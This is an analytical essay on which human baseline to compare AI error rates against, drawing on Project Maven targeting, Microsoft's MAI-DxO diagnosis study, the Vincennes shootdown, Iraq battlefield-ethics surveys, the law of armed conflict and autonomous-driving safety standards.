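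The best-known comparison between analysts and targeting software became public in 2024. Analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects 84% of the time, while the Maven software was right about 60% of the time, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of reporting by Bloomberg. At those rates, the analysts would misidentify 160 of 1,000 objects and the software about 400.

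The summary gives no sample size, time limit or description of the images, so it is hard to tell how widely the result applies. According to the summary, though, Maven's training data came largely from deserts and its success rate dropped elsewhere. The analysts are also hard to classify, because they were specialists compared with infantry soldiers but the ordinary operators in a unit that already employed them.

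Other early figures for Maven seem to contradict each other. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an accuracy of about 80% one week after combat trials began. But Kraus (2026) writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. Both figures could be true if they measure different things. Suppose 100 people appear in drone footage, and the software finds 80 of them but also marks 100 bushes and shadows as people. It has found 80% of the people, but 56% of its detections are wrong (100 of 180).

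Later figures show how much the setting matters. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that some Maven models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The review gives no human score for comparison, and analysts trained in Afghanistan might have done worse in the jungle too.

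The 84% and 60% figures show that the software could be worse than a human, although one member of the Maven team told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human". It could also be better. In an early raid that Kraus describes, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Humans can therefore do better on average even if the software did better in the most memorable case.

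The test is now mainly of historical interest. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says that the system's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024. No later test comparing Maven with analysts appears to be public. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson argues that the public still needs concrete examples of where the algorithms are and are not reliable.

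### How tools change an expert's score

Two versions of a Microsoft study of medical diagnosis show how much an expert baseline depends on what the experts are allowed to use. Diagnosis differs from triage, because a doctor who mistakes one emergency for another may still be right that the patient cannot wait. Most wrong diagnoses are also not lethal, so the study provides little evidence of how often doctors or AI would make fatal mistakes.

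The AI system MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors, using several AI agents that propose diagnoses, debate them, question the patient and order tests. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. There were 304 cases, and 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%, according to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026). The physicians were not allowed to use reference books or web searches.

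Microsoft published a new version in *Science* in October 2026 that included physicians who could use textbooks and search the web. They were right in 36% of the difficult cases, compared with 22% for physicians without these aids and 83% for MAI-DxO, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*.

| Who diagnosed the difficult cases (2026) | Correct | Wrong, per 100 cases |
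|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 22% | 78 |
| Physicians with references | 36% | 64 |
| MAI-DxO | 83% | 17 |

The system was therefore almost four times as accurate as one group of physicians and just over twice as accurate as the other. If the two groups were otherwise similar, references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. Comparing the two groups within the 2026 study is safer than comparing 36% with the 20% from 2025, because different physicians may have taken part each year.

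The choice of cases also matters. The Stack's article on the 2025 results, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, was subtitled "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?", after a medical saying in which zebras are rare diseases and horses are common ones. The 2026 study also used more typical cases from American emergency departments. The physicians did better on these, at 47%, and MAI-DxO scored 80%. The AI's advantage was smaller but still large, so its success did not depend on unusual diseases.

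Neither version shows how the AI compares with specialists. The physicians in the 2026 study were general practitioners and general internists, whereas specialists or multidisciplinary teams would usually handle the hardest cases, as IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes. For those cases, the generalists were neither the usual operators nor the best available experts. They would be a more suitable baseline for a remote clinic whose patients cannot reach a specialist. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could show how the system compares with a hospital's own doctors.

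Better tools could improve soldiers' decisions too. JCOA notes that a sniper's scope can help soldiers see whether someone is carrying a long-handled tool or a gun. Poor tools can make mistakes more likely. At some checkpoints, soldiers warned approaching drivers with green lasers, but some drivers took green to mean "go", kept driving and came under fire. A baseline from those checkpoints would include errors caused partly by the colour of the laser.

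### When experts are scarce

The main argument for the expert baseline is that it shows what is achievable. If skilled analysts can identify 84% of the objects in a set of images, the images do not explain why a system identifies only 60%. When a mistake can kill someone, it also seems wrong to accept a standard that skilled people already exceed.

The argument for using ordinary operators as the baseline is that they are the people the system would replace or assist. If a military rejects a system because the best specialists outperform it, units without those specialists may have to rely on people who make more mistakes than the system.

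There may be too few experts to do the work. CSIS reports that during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military had more cameras recording video than trained analysts to watch it, and that nobody reviewed the footage from some drones. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. At that rate, keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. Strikes have come faster since Maven was introduced, which makes the shortage harder to ignore. Adding more people doesn't always solve the problem. Manson describes five people watching drone feeds all day and still missing a lot.

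The expert baseline still matters when experts are scarce, because someone has to decide which work the available experts do. Suppose a unit must label 10,000 images, but its senior specialists have time for only 2,000. As in the original example, the error rates are 2% for specialists, 3% for the system and 5% for ordinary analysts.

| Who labels the 10,000 images (invented figures) | Mistakes |
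|---|---|
| Specialists label 2,000, ordinary analysts 8,000 | 440 |
| The system labels all of them | 300 |
| Specialists label 2,000, the system 8,000 | 280 |
| Specialists label all of them, if there were enough | 200 |

The best arrangement available uses both the system and the specialists. If the unit judges the system only against specialists, the system fails, and the unit keeps an arrangement that produces 440 mistakes. The system passes when ordinary analysts are the only standard, but the unit might then use it for every image and make 20 more mistakes than if it had kept the specialists at work. The calculation assumes all the images are equally difficult. If the system does worst on the hardest ones, the unit would gain more by sending those to the specialists.

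Armies and hospitals can make more expert time available by training more experts or freeing up the time of those they have. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, has said that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. If software that only gathered data cut the 97% to 90%, the same analysts would have more than three times as much time for analysis. Since much of Maven's value lies in bringing data together, a test could compare three groups: analysts with their old tools, analysts with the combined data but no AI labels, and analysts with both. Without the second group, the evaluator could not tell how much of any improvement came from the AI's judgment and how much from better access to information.

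## People under stress, fatigue and time pressure

The stressed-operator baseline is people's error rate when they decide under the danger, workload, lack of sleep and time limits they actually face. The ordinary-operator baseline averages over good and bad conditions, which can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a ship's crew misidentifies 2% of aircraft when calm and 20% when under fire, and makes 5% of its decisions under fire. Its overall error rate is 2.9% (0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%). A system with a 3% error rate in both conditions is slightly worse than the crew overall, but makes far fewer mistakes under fire.

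Frightened people may act on weaker evidence because waiting seems dangerous. Tired people react more slowly and overlook things, and people with too much to do have less time to check what others tell them. Expectations also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. It is a mistake to misread new evidence so that it fits what one already believes, but it is reasonable to consider how common attackers are. Suppose a radar pattern is four times as likely to come from an attacker as from an airliner. If one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, an aircraft showing that pattern has only a 0.4% chance of being an attacker. If one in five is hostile, the chance is 50%. Software given the same intelligence should change its estimate too.

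### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with data the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded.

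The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns was out of action, so the ship was turning sharply to keep the other pointed at the boats. In the control room, equipment fell and displays flickered. The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Intelligence reports had warned of some kind of unusual assault over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late, so it didn't match the airline timetable the crew checked.

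About three minutes after the ship's radar detected the airliner, an operator reported that it might be an F-14. Aircraft send transponder codes to identify themselves, and his console had shown one that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. Investigators concluded that he had left the console set to pick up signals near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds after the airliner departed. The code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground.

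The report of an F-14 spread through the control room. One officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain William Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Another operator then began reporting that it was descending, and 20 to 30 seconds later Rogers decided to fire, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of the possible threat.

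| | What the ship's system recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at missile launch | 12,950 feet | Often 7,000 to 8,000 feet |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | One that civilian aircraft use | One associated with F-14s |

Some of these errors may have arisen after the decision. One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner did not reach that altitude until 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea. Navy medical staff who advised the investigators thought that stress might have played a major role, and that the operator reporting the descent had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an expected attack. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* cites the Vincennes as an example of this scenario fulfilment, which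 he hopes robots will avoid.

Another American ship, the Sides, was tracking the same aircraft but was not in the gun battle. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and two of its crew identified it as an Iranian passenger flight. Comparing the two crews does not isolate the effect of combat stress, because the airliner was heading towards the Vincennes and would pass the Sides at a distance, which gave the captain of the Sides another reason not to worry.

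Officials disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes mattered. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's recorded data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correcting the errors would have changed the decision. Even without the F-14 report, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was still approaching without answering. If Crowe was right, a machine that read every instrument correctly but followed the same rules might also have fired. The recordings are strong evidence that the crew made mistakes under pressure, but weaker evidence that those mistakes caused the deaths.

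The equipment contributed too. The large display in front of the captain did not show altitude, and the operator had to move the console's listening area by hand as an aircraft flew away. A better display might have prevented some of the mistakes that seem to come from human psychology in this case. A 1992 thesis in the document archive The Black Vault also examines organisational and contextual factors beyond stress.

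One disaster is not enough to calculate an error rate. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and American crews left nearly all of them alone, but most of those decisions were easy. The relevant denominator is the number of airliners that flew towards a ship during a battle, and the investigators did not count those.

The case also shows how stress can corrupt ground truth. The ship's crew first reported destroying an F-14. Crowe then said publicly that the plane had been diving outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The recordings showed that it had been climbing inside the corridor. Many combat decisions leave no such recordings, so evaluators may have to rely on the memories of the people whose accuracy they are measuring.

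### The 2006 survey of soldiers and Marines in Iraq

Arkin's other main evidence about people at war comes from the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team, which surveyed troops in Iraq between August and October 2006. The team collected anonymous questionnaires from 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and held group discussions. It asked about battlefield ethics for the first time, at the request of commanders in Iraq.

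*Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007), an Army summary, states that about 10% of the troops surveyed reported mistreating civilians. The survey defined this as unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property, or unnecessarily hitting or kicking a civilian. Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of a mental-health problem were nearly twice as likely to report it as those without.

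The published figures do not fit together well. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports from the same survey that 13% of the soldiers had damaged property and 6% had hit or kicked a civilian. The 173 soldiers who had damaged property alone make up 9.8% of all the soldiers and Marines surveyed. An overall figure of about 10% could therefore be right only if almost no Marines had mistreated anyone and almost no soldiers had hit or kicked someone without also damaging property.

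Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, lists the survey's findings among human failings on the battlefield. Duck of Minerva's *Ethical Robots on the Battlefield?* (2017) replies to people who use the survey to argue for robot soldiers. It points out that about 90% of the troops did not report mistreating anyone, and it treats the results as a reason to improve the conditions in which soldiers serve.

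Neither percentage is an error rate, because both count people instead of decisions. Suppose 100 soldiers each have 200 encounters with civilians, and ten of them each mistreat someone once. Then 10% of the soldiers have mistreated a civilian, but only 0.05% of encounters involved mistreatment. If those ten soldiers each did so 20 times, the rate per encounter would be 1%.

The survey also measured misconduct, which is different from misidentification. A soldier who kicks a man at a checkpoint may know that he is a civilian. Smashing a door is much less serious than killing someone. The answers depended on soldiers' honesty and on their own idea of what was "necessary", a vague wording the researchers chose partly to encourage honesty. The survey supports Arkin's point that robots would not mistreat people out of anger, but offers little evidence on whether robots would recognise civilians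 more accurately.

Later research makes the link with combat clearer. After giving soldiers in one brigade ethics training, Warner and colleagues surveyed 421 of them and scored their combat experiences on a scale from 0 to 45. Each additional point was associated with about 7% higher odds of mistreating civilians, after adjusting for mental health, rank and other factors. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base scored about 11 points higher on average than the rest, which corresponds to roughly double the odds (1.07^11 ≈ 2.1). Post-traumatic stress disorder was no longer linked to mistreatment once the researchers adjusted for combat.

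These are only associations. Soldiers who leave the base more often see more combat, but they also meet more civilians and so have more chances to mistreat them. Only 28 soldiers in the sample reported mistreatment, so the estimates are imprecise. In a separate analysis, Wilk, Bliese and colleagues (2013), in *Unethical battlefield conduct reported by soldiers serving in the Iraq War*, also found a link between aggression and unethical conduct.

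### Measured effects on shooting and triage

Experiments can measure accuracy more directly. In 2012 the Dutch psychologist Arne Nieuwenhuys and colleagues published a test in which 36 police officers had to decide whether to shoot suspects who suddenly appeared on a screen. Some suspects had a gun and fired, while others were unarmed and surrendered. Each officer took the test with and without a device that could shoot small plastic bullets back. When the device was on, the officers were more inclined to shoot, mistakenly shot more surrendering suspects and aimed less accurately. They looked at much the same things in both conditions, which suggests that anxiety changed how they acted on what they saw.

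An overall error rate can stay the same even when stress changes which errors people make. Suppose officers face 100 armed and 100 unarmed suspects. When calm, they fail to shoot 10 of the armed suspects and wrongly shoot 5 of the unarmed ones. When anxious, they fail to shoot 4 and wrongly shoot 11. They make 15 mistakes in both cases, but shoot more than twice as many unarmed people when anxious.

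Plastic bullets hurt but rarely do serious harm, so the experiment may understate the effect of real danger. Police officers are also trained differently from soldiers. The study is good evidence that a threat can make people quicker to shoot, but it can't provide an error rate for troops in battle.

The effect of stress on triage is harder to isolate in the field. Christopher Aylwin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2006 that rescuers sent 55 casualties to hospital as priority cases after the London bombings of July 2005, and that 20 of them were critically injured. The other 35, or 64%, were over-triaged. Over-triage was lower where teams with advanced medical training sorted the casualties at the scene.

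Stress may not explain that 64%. Rescuers often over-triage deliberately because missing a critical injury can be fatal, and nobody sorted the same casualties in calm conditions. A better test would give the same nurses equally difficult simulated cases with and without noise, interruptions and a time limit. An evaluator could then measure how much of the error rate came from pressure and how much from the difficulty of the cases.

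### Arguments for and against using this baseline

The main argument for using stressed people as the baseline is that they are often the real alternative to the AI. Testing rested people in a quiet room would overestimate how well a ship's crew identifies aircraft during a battle. Arkin argues that modern war puts soldiers in conditions "under which no human being was ever designed to function". If a crew has four minutes to identify an aircraft, the error rate of people who have an hour would do little to predict how many civilians will die.

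The main argument against this baseline is that commanders and governments cause some of the stress. The 2006 survey team recommended shorter deployments or longer breaks between them. The soldiers had been in Iraq for nine months on average, but only 5% had taken rest leave there. According to the Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), however, the Pentagon had extended Army tours, and the Senate asked whether it had considered the link between longer deployments and mental-health problems. The brigade that Warner and colleagues studied was in Iraq for 15 months. Their analysis of a 2007 follow-up survey found that soldiers who had been there longer reported more unethical behaviour.

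Shorter tours cost more because they require more soldiers. In the U.S. Army's *Army Releases Fifth Mental Health Study*, an official named Pollock argues that a larger force would expose each soldier to the strain of deployment less often. A government considering AI to reduce mistakes should compare the cost of the AI with the cost of recruiting more people.

Training can also help. Before the brigade's ethics training, 13.6% of the soldiers surveyed reported unnecessarily damaging property, compared with 5.0% three to four months afterwards. The training consisted of 60 to 90 minutes of discussions of film clips, led by the soldiers' own commanders. Warner and colleagues did not randomly assign soldiers to the training, and some may have become less willing to admit misconduct after hearing their commanders condemn it. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat stressed troops' behaviour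 as fixed.

More time might also prevent mistakes, though commanders can't always provide it. Crowe noted that no machine could have moved the Vincennes further from the airfield. But the investigators proposed ways to make such decisions easier, including sending airliners across the Gulf above 25,000 feet, where a crew would be unlikely to consider them a threat. Automated identification was therefore not the only alternative to relying on a frightened crew. In some newer operations, the time pressure comes partly from AI that proposes targets faster than people can check them.

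The baseline also has to match the job. An analyst watching drone footage from another continent may be tired and overworked but isn't in danger of being shot, so a survey of infantry in Iraq is weak evidence about that analyst's mistakes. An emergency nurse faces interruptions and a crowded waiting room. The evidence in a capital case may distress jurors, but they don't have to decide in seconds. Evaluators should measure the pressures of each job instead of using an error rate from combat.

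An evaluator can accept both arguments by reporting two human baselines. One describes people in present conditions and shows whether the AI would reduce mistakes if nothing else changed. The other describes the same people after affordable improvements to their rest, training and equipment, and shows whether those improvements would reduce mistakes as much as the AI would.

### Testing the AI in its own bad conditions

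Under the symmetry requirement, evaluators who judge people at their worst must also test the AI in conditions that are bad for it. These include fog, enemy deception, faulty data and unfamiliar terrain, which hampered some Maven models in the Philippines.

Suppose the target-recognition system in the earlier example is wrong in 3% of cases only when the weather is clear.

| Mistakes per 1,000 images (invented figures) | Clear weather | Fog |
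|---|---|---|
| Target-recognition system | 30 | 120 |
| Rested analysts | 50 | 70 |
| Exhausted analysts | 90 | 130 |

The manufacturer could compare its system in clear weather, where it makes 30 mistakes, with exhausted analysts in fog, who make 130. An opponent could compare the system in fog, where it makes 120 mistakes, with rested analysts in clear weather, who make 50. Both comparisons are unfair because the system and the analysts are tested in different weather. On the same images, the system beats both groups of analysts in clear weather, but only the exhausted group in fog.

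The overall result depends on how common each condition is. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 images are clear and 300 are foggy, and exhausted analysts label half of each kind.

| Who labels the 1,000 images (invented figures) | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Present staff, half of them exhausted | 79 |
| The system | 57 |
| The same staff, all rested | 56 |
| The system in clear weather, rested staff in fog | 42 |

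The system would prevent 22 mistakes compared with present staffing, but letting the analysts sleep would prevent 23. Using the system in clear weather and rested analysts in fog would prevent the most. If fog covered 700 of the 1,000 images instead, the system would make 93 mistakes and the present staff 91, so the present staff would do better than the system even though the accuracy of each in clear weather and in fog had not changed.

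Evaluators should choose conditions that are likely to occur in use, include those that are hard for people or for software, and weight each by how often they expect it. The conditions need not be equally hard for both, because people and software have different weaknesses. Running all night doesn't strain a computer, for example, and a person may recognize a crude decoy that fools an algorithm.

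Deception is difficult to weight in this way because an enemy can create the conditions in which a system fails. The Vincennes investigators warned that any aircraft could broadcast the type of code Flight 655 was using. A program that relied on the code would have classified the airliner correctly, but it would also have let through an attacker broadcasting the same code. Tests should therefore include opponents who know how the system works and try to fool it, and human operators should face the same tricks.

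Evaluators need to test separately how people and AI handle faulty data. The Aegis system recorded Flight 655 accurately, which makes automation look attractive in hindsight, but Aegis was not designed to identify types of aircraft, and its long-range radar gave less warning than usual because the ship was close to land. An automated classifier that took input from the operator's misdirected console could have received the same false F-14 signal. An evaluator would have to give it that signal to find out whether it would have done better than the crew.

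## The careful and competent person as a legal standard

Ordinary, expert and stressed baselines come from measuring people, but the law more often relies on an imagined person who acts with proper care. Legislators and judges set this standard by deciding how such a person would behave, so applying it doesn't require knowing anyone's error rate. An army can't lower the standard by exhausting its soldiers or training them badly.

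### The reasonable commander

In war, the imagined person is the reasonable commander. The test grew out of the Hostages Case, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had ordered his troops to destroy homes across northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not pursue in strength, and in 1948 the tribunal accepted that the destruction looked unnecessary in hindsight. It acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary at the time, but convicted him of other crimes.

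Under the resulting principle, which lawyers call the Rendulic rule, a court must judge a military decision on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a test of reasonableness in the trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. An honest belief is no longer enough, because a commander who formed it carelessly can fail this test.

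The standard therefore varies with what a person can notice. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics of war at Hamburg University of Technology, compares infantry clearing a trench with a pilot attacking it from the air. Infantry who are close enough to hear a wounded enemy scream and see that he can no longer fight must spare him. The law does not blame the pilot for missing what nobody could have noticed from a fast aircraft.

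A reasonable commander can still make terrible mistakes. In August 2021 the US military mistook an aid worker in Kabul for a terrorist and killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in a drone strike. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other causes, but found no violation of the law of war.

Margulies explains how such gaps arise in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (2023). Suppose a targeting team has only blurry video because its army managed its supplies badly. Better video would have shown the civilians, so the army could have prevented their deaths. But the officer planning the attack can't fix the army's supply problems beforehand, and breaks the law only if a reasonable commander would have found the video too unclear to tell fighters from civilians.

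The reasonable commander is hard to use as a baseline for error rates. Suppose soldiers attack the wrong target 50 times in 1,000 attacks, and reasonable commanders with the same information would have made 40 of those mistakes. A system that made 45 mistakes in the same attacks would do better than the soldiers but worse than the legal standard. But investigators would have to review every case to arrive at the figure of 40, and lawyers would probably disagree about many of them.

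Better tools can also raise the standard. If software marks a figure in the blurry video as a probable child, the standard becomes what a reasonable commander would do after seeing that warning.

### Wood's argument that the law governs attacks, not weapons

Wood argues that the law of distinction does not require a weapon to reliably tell civilians from fighters, in reply to critics who often say that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot do this. Rifles and bombs cannot do it either. The law imposes the duty on the people who attack, and the legal test is whether they directed a particular attack at a military objective. A weapon that sometimes mistakes construction vehicles for tanks may therefore be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful beside a building site.

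Wood illustrates this with an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work inside. He supposes the target is important enough for proportionality to permit up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker has a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, and a small autonomous drone, which recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone would probably kill three to five civilians because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephones for pistols.

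Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too, because the commander has aimed both at the command centre and expects both to kill civilians. Since the drone would kill fewer, the duty to minimise civilian harm would even make choosing the bomb illegal.

The example looks different if the alternative is a team of soldiers, who would enter the building and have to judge each person before shooting, treating anyone whose status was in doubt as a civilian. On Wood's account, the commander fulfills these duties when launching the drone, and needs only to keep the expected number of mistaken killings within the limits of precaution and proportionality. If the drone shot a secretary for holding a telephone, she would count as incidental harm, as if she had been standing too close to a soldier. Replacing soldiers with drones could then weaken each civilian's protection, even if fewer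 people died overall.

Additional Protocol I also forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, so a weapon can fail this test however carefully people use it. Wood accepts the test but says the drone passes because the commander can direct it at the building. The disagreement is about whether the objective is the building or each person the drone selects. For a bomb, the objective is clearly the building, but when a weapon selects and shoots people one at a time, it seems more natural to treat each person as the objective.

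Wood's argument is more convincing as a comparison of outcomes. If the bomb is the only alternative, rejecting the drone for failing to match an ideal soldier would leave more civilians dead. He still uses a human baseline, though, when he writes, citing Heller, that a weapon for use against uniformed troops should recognise uniforms about as well as a human combatant could in a similar situation.

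Even if Wood is right about the law, legality is a low standard for a government choosing software. Margulies argues that the duty of constant care applies to states as well as individual commanders, and requires them to work to improve the technology, training and procedures that lead to avoidable deaths. On that view, a state that knew its drone mistook mops for rifles would have to try to fix the drone, even if each attack had been lawful.

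### Wood's argument that users affect reliability

Wood also argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that it is rarely helpful to ask whether a weapon is reliable in general, because reliability depends on the task and on who is using it. He concludes that we should compare people using conventional weapons with people using autonomous or AI-enabled ones, and that it is a mistake to compare a machine's reliability with a person's.

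Suppose an autonomous anti-tank weapon attacks one in five of the construction vehicles it encounters. A commander who sends it into an area with ten such vehicles should expect two mistaken attacks. A commander who sends the same weapon into an area with 100 should expect 20, and so has used it ten times as badly.

A critic can accept all this and still insist on measuring the weapon alone. The first commander needs the one-in-five figure to make a good decision. Nobody may be able to correct the weapon after launch, so a skilled user can reduce mistakes only by limiting where and when it operates. A user who doesn't know that road workers have arrived can't protect them. Judging only the combination also lets manufacturers blame any failure on the user.

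Evaluators therefore need both figures. The weapon's own error rate tells commanders what to guard against, and the joint rate shows whether they succeed.

### The competent and careful driver in UN rules

Regulators of automated cars have done the most to turn the imagined careful person into a standard they can test. Driving differs from targeting, triage and sentencing, but driving errors can also kill people.

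UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and take over the driving for part of a journey. It requires them to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. It includes two mathematical models of such a driver to help regulators decide which crashes that driver would avoid. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) describes how both models respond when another car cuts in.

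In the first model, the driver begins to perceive a cut-in when the other car moves more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the cars would otherwise collide within two seconds, and the car reaches its full deceleration of 7.6 metres per second squared 0.6 seconds after braking starts. The second model uses fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree, so the driver can brake gently at first and harder as the risk grows.

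These numbers determine which crashes count as preventable. Suppose a car cuts in while travelling 10 metres per second slower than the car behind, and holds that speed. The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres while the first model reacts and by about 9.5 metres while it brakes, so the model needs a gap of roughly 21 metres to avoid a crash. If an automated car starts with a gap of 25 metres and still hits the other vehicle, the crash was preventable and the automated car did worse than the standard. A crash from a gap of 15 metres counts as unpreventable. Adding half a second to the model's reaction time would raise the required gap to 26 metres, so the crash at 25 metres would also count as unpreventable.

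Olleja and colleagues tested whether the models behave like careful people. They took 38 near-crashes from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers driving, and left out drivers whose distraction contributed to the danger. They reconstructed each event on a computer, removed the driver's braking, and let each model respond instead.

All 38 real drivers had avoided a crash. The first model generally braked later than they had and crashed three times. The second braked much earlier than the real drivers, possibly because it was too sensitive to small sideways movements. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is less competent and careful than it should be, and that the second seems overly careful.

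The comparison somewhat favours the real drivers because the researchers selected events that had not ended in a crash. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since only three of the 685 events in the wider set were crashes, though some events in that set were less dangerous. A car could therefore match the first model and still crash in situations that attentive people handled.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, they use the same standard but are less specific about how to measure it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises guidance that treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Under this guidance,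 manufacturers must explain how they apply the concept, and may use a model of a driver, a list of good behaviours or both. This avoids writing a flawed model into law but lets each manufacturer propose its own baseline.

### The British version

Under Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what one would expect of a competent and careful driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles designed to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that they make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

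In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft of the principles for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the draft, the careful and competent driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The government proposes this driver as the minimum standard and rejects a higher one, partly because a stricter rule would delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

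The draft also rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. For some years, British trials will be too small to show whether a vehicle has met such a target, and collision figures become available only after the government has authorised the vehicle. Regulators will instead look for behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which a careful and competent driver is someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Evaluators could then test real people rather than rely on an imagined driver.

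The consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the full regulatory framework should follow by late 2027.

### Waymo's attentive driver and the average driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares them with two human baselines. One is NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), a model of an unimpaired driver who is always looking at the danger. The other is the average driver in the same areas.

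*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive driver before releasing software. Researchers fitted the model's response times to those of real drivers who were watching the road when a conflict began. Waymo then simulates dangers created by other road users and compares its system's collisions and injuries with the model's. It can make the test harder or easier by changing the model's response time, much like choosing a faster or slower group of human drivers. It gives the model a shorter response time in conflicts with people such as pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with other vehicles.

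In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reported simulations of a small set of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They put the attentive model and Waymo's system in turn in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and the system avoided 75%, so the system had a third fewer collisions (25% against 37.5%).

The advantage over the average driver is much larger. Waymo has published figures covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

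| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Average human driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The change from a third to 82% or 95% is only partly due to the baseline, because the smaller figure comes from simulated fatal crashes and an older version of the software, and the larger ones come from real roads. But the direction of the change is expected, since the attentive driver is never drunk, asleep or looking at a phone.

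The average driver isn't a fixed standard either. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local average but would be only 66% below the Phoenix one. To account for such differences, Waymo weights the human figures towards the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts them for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

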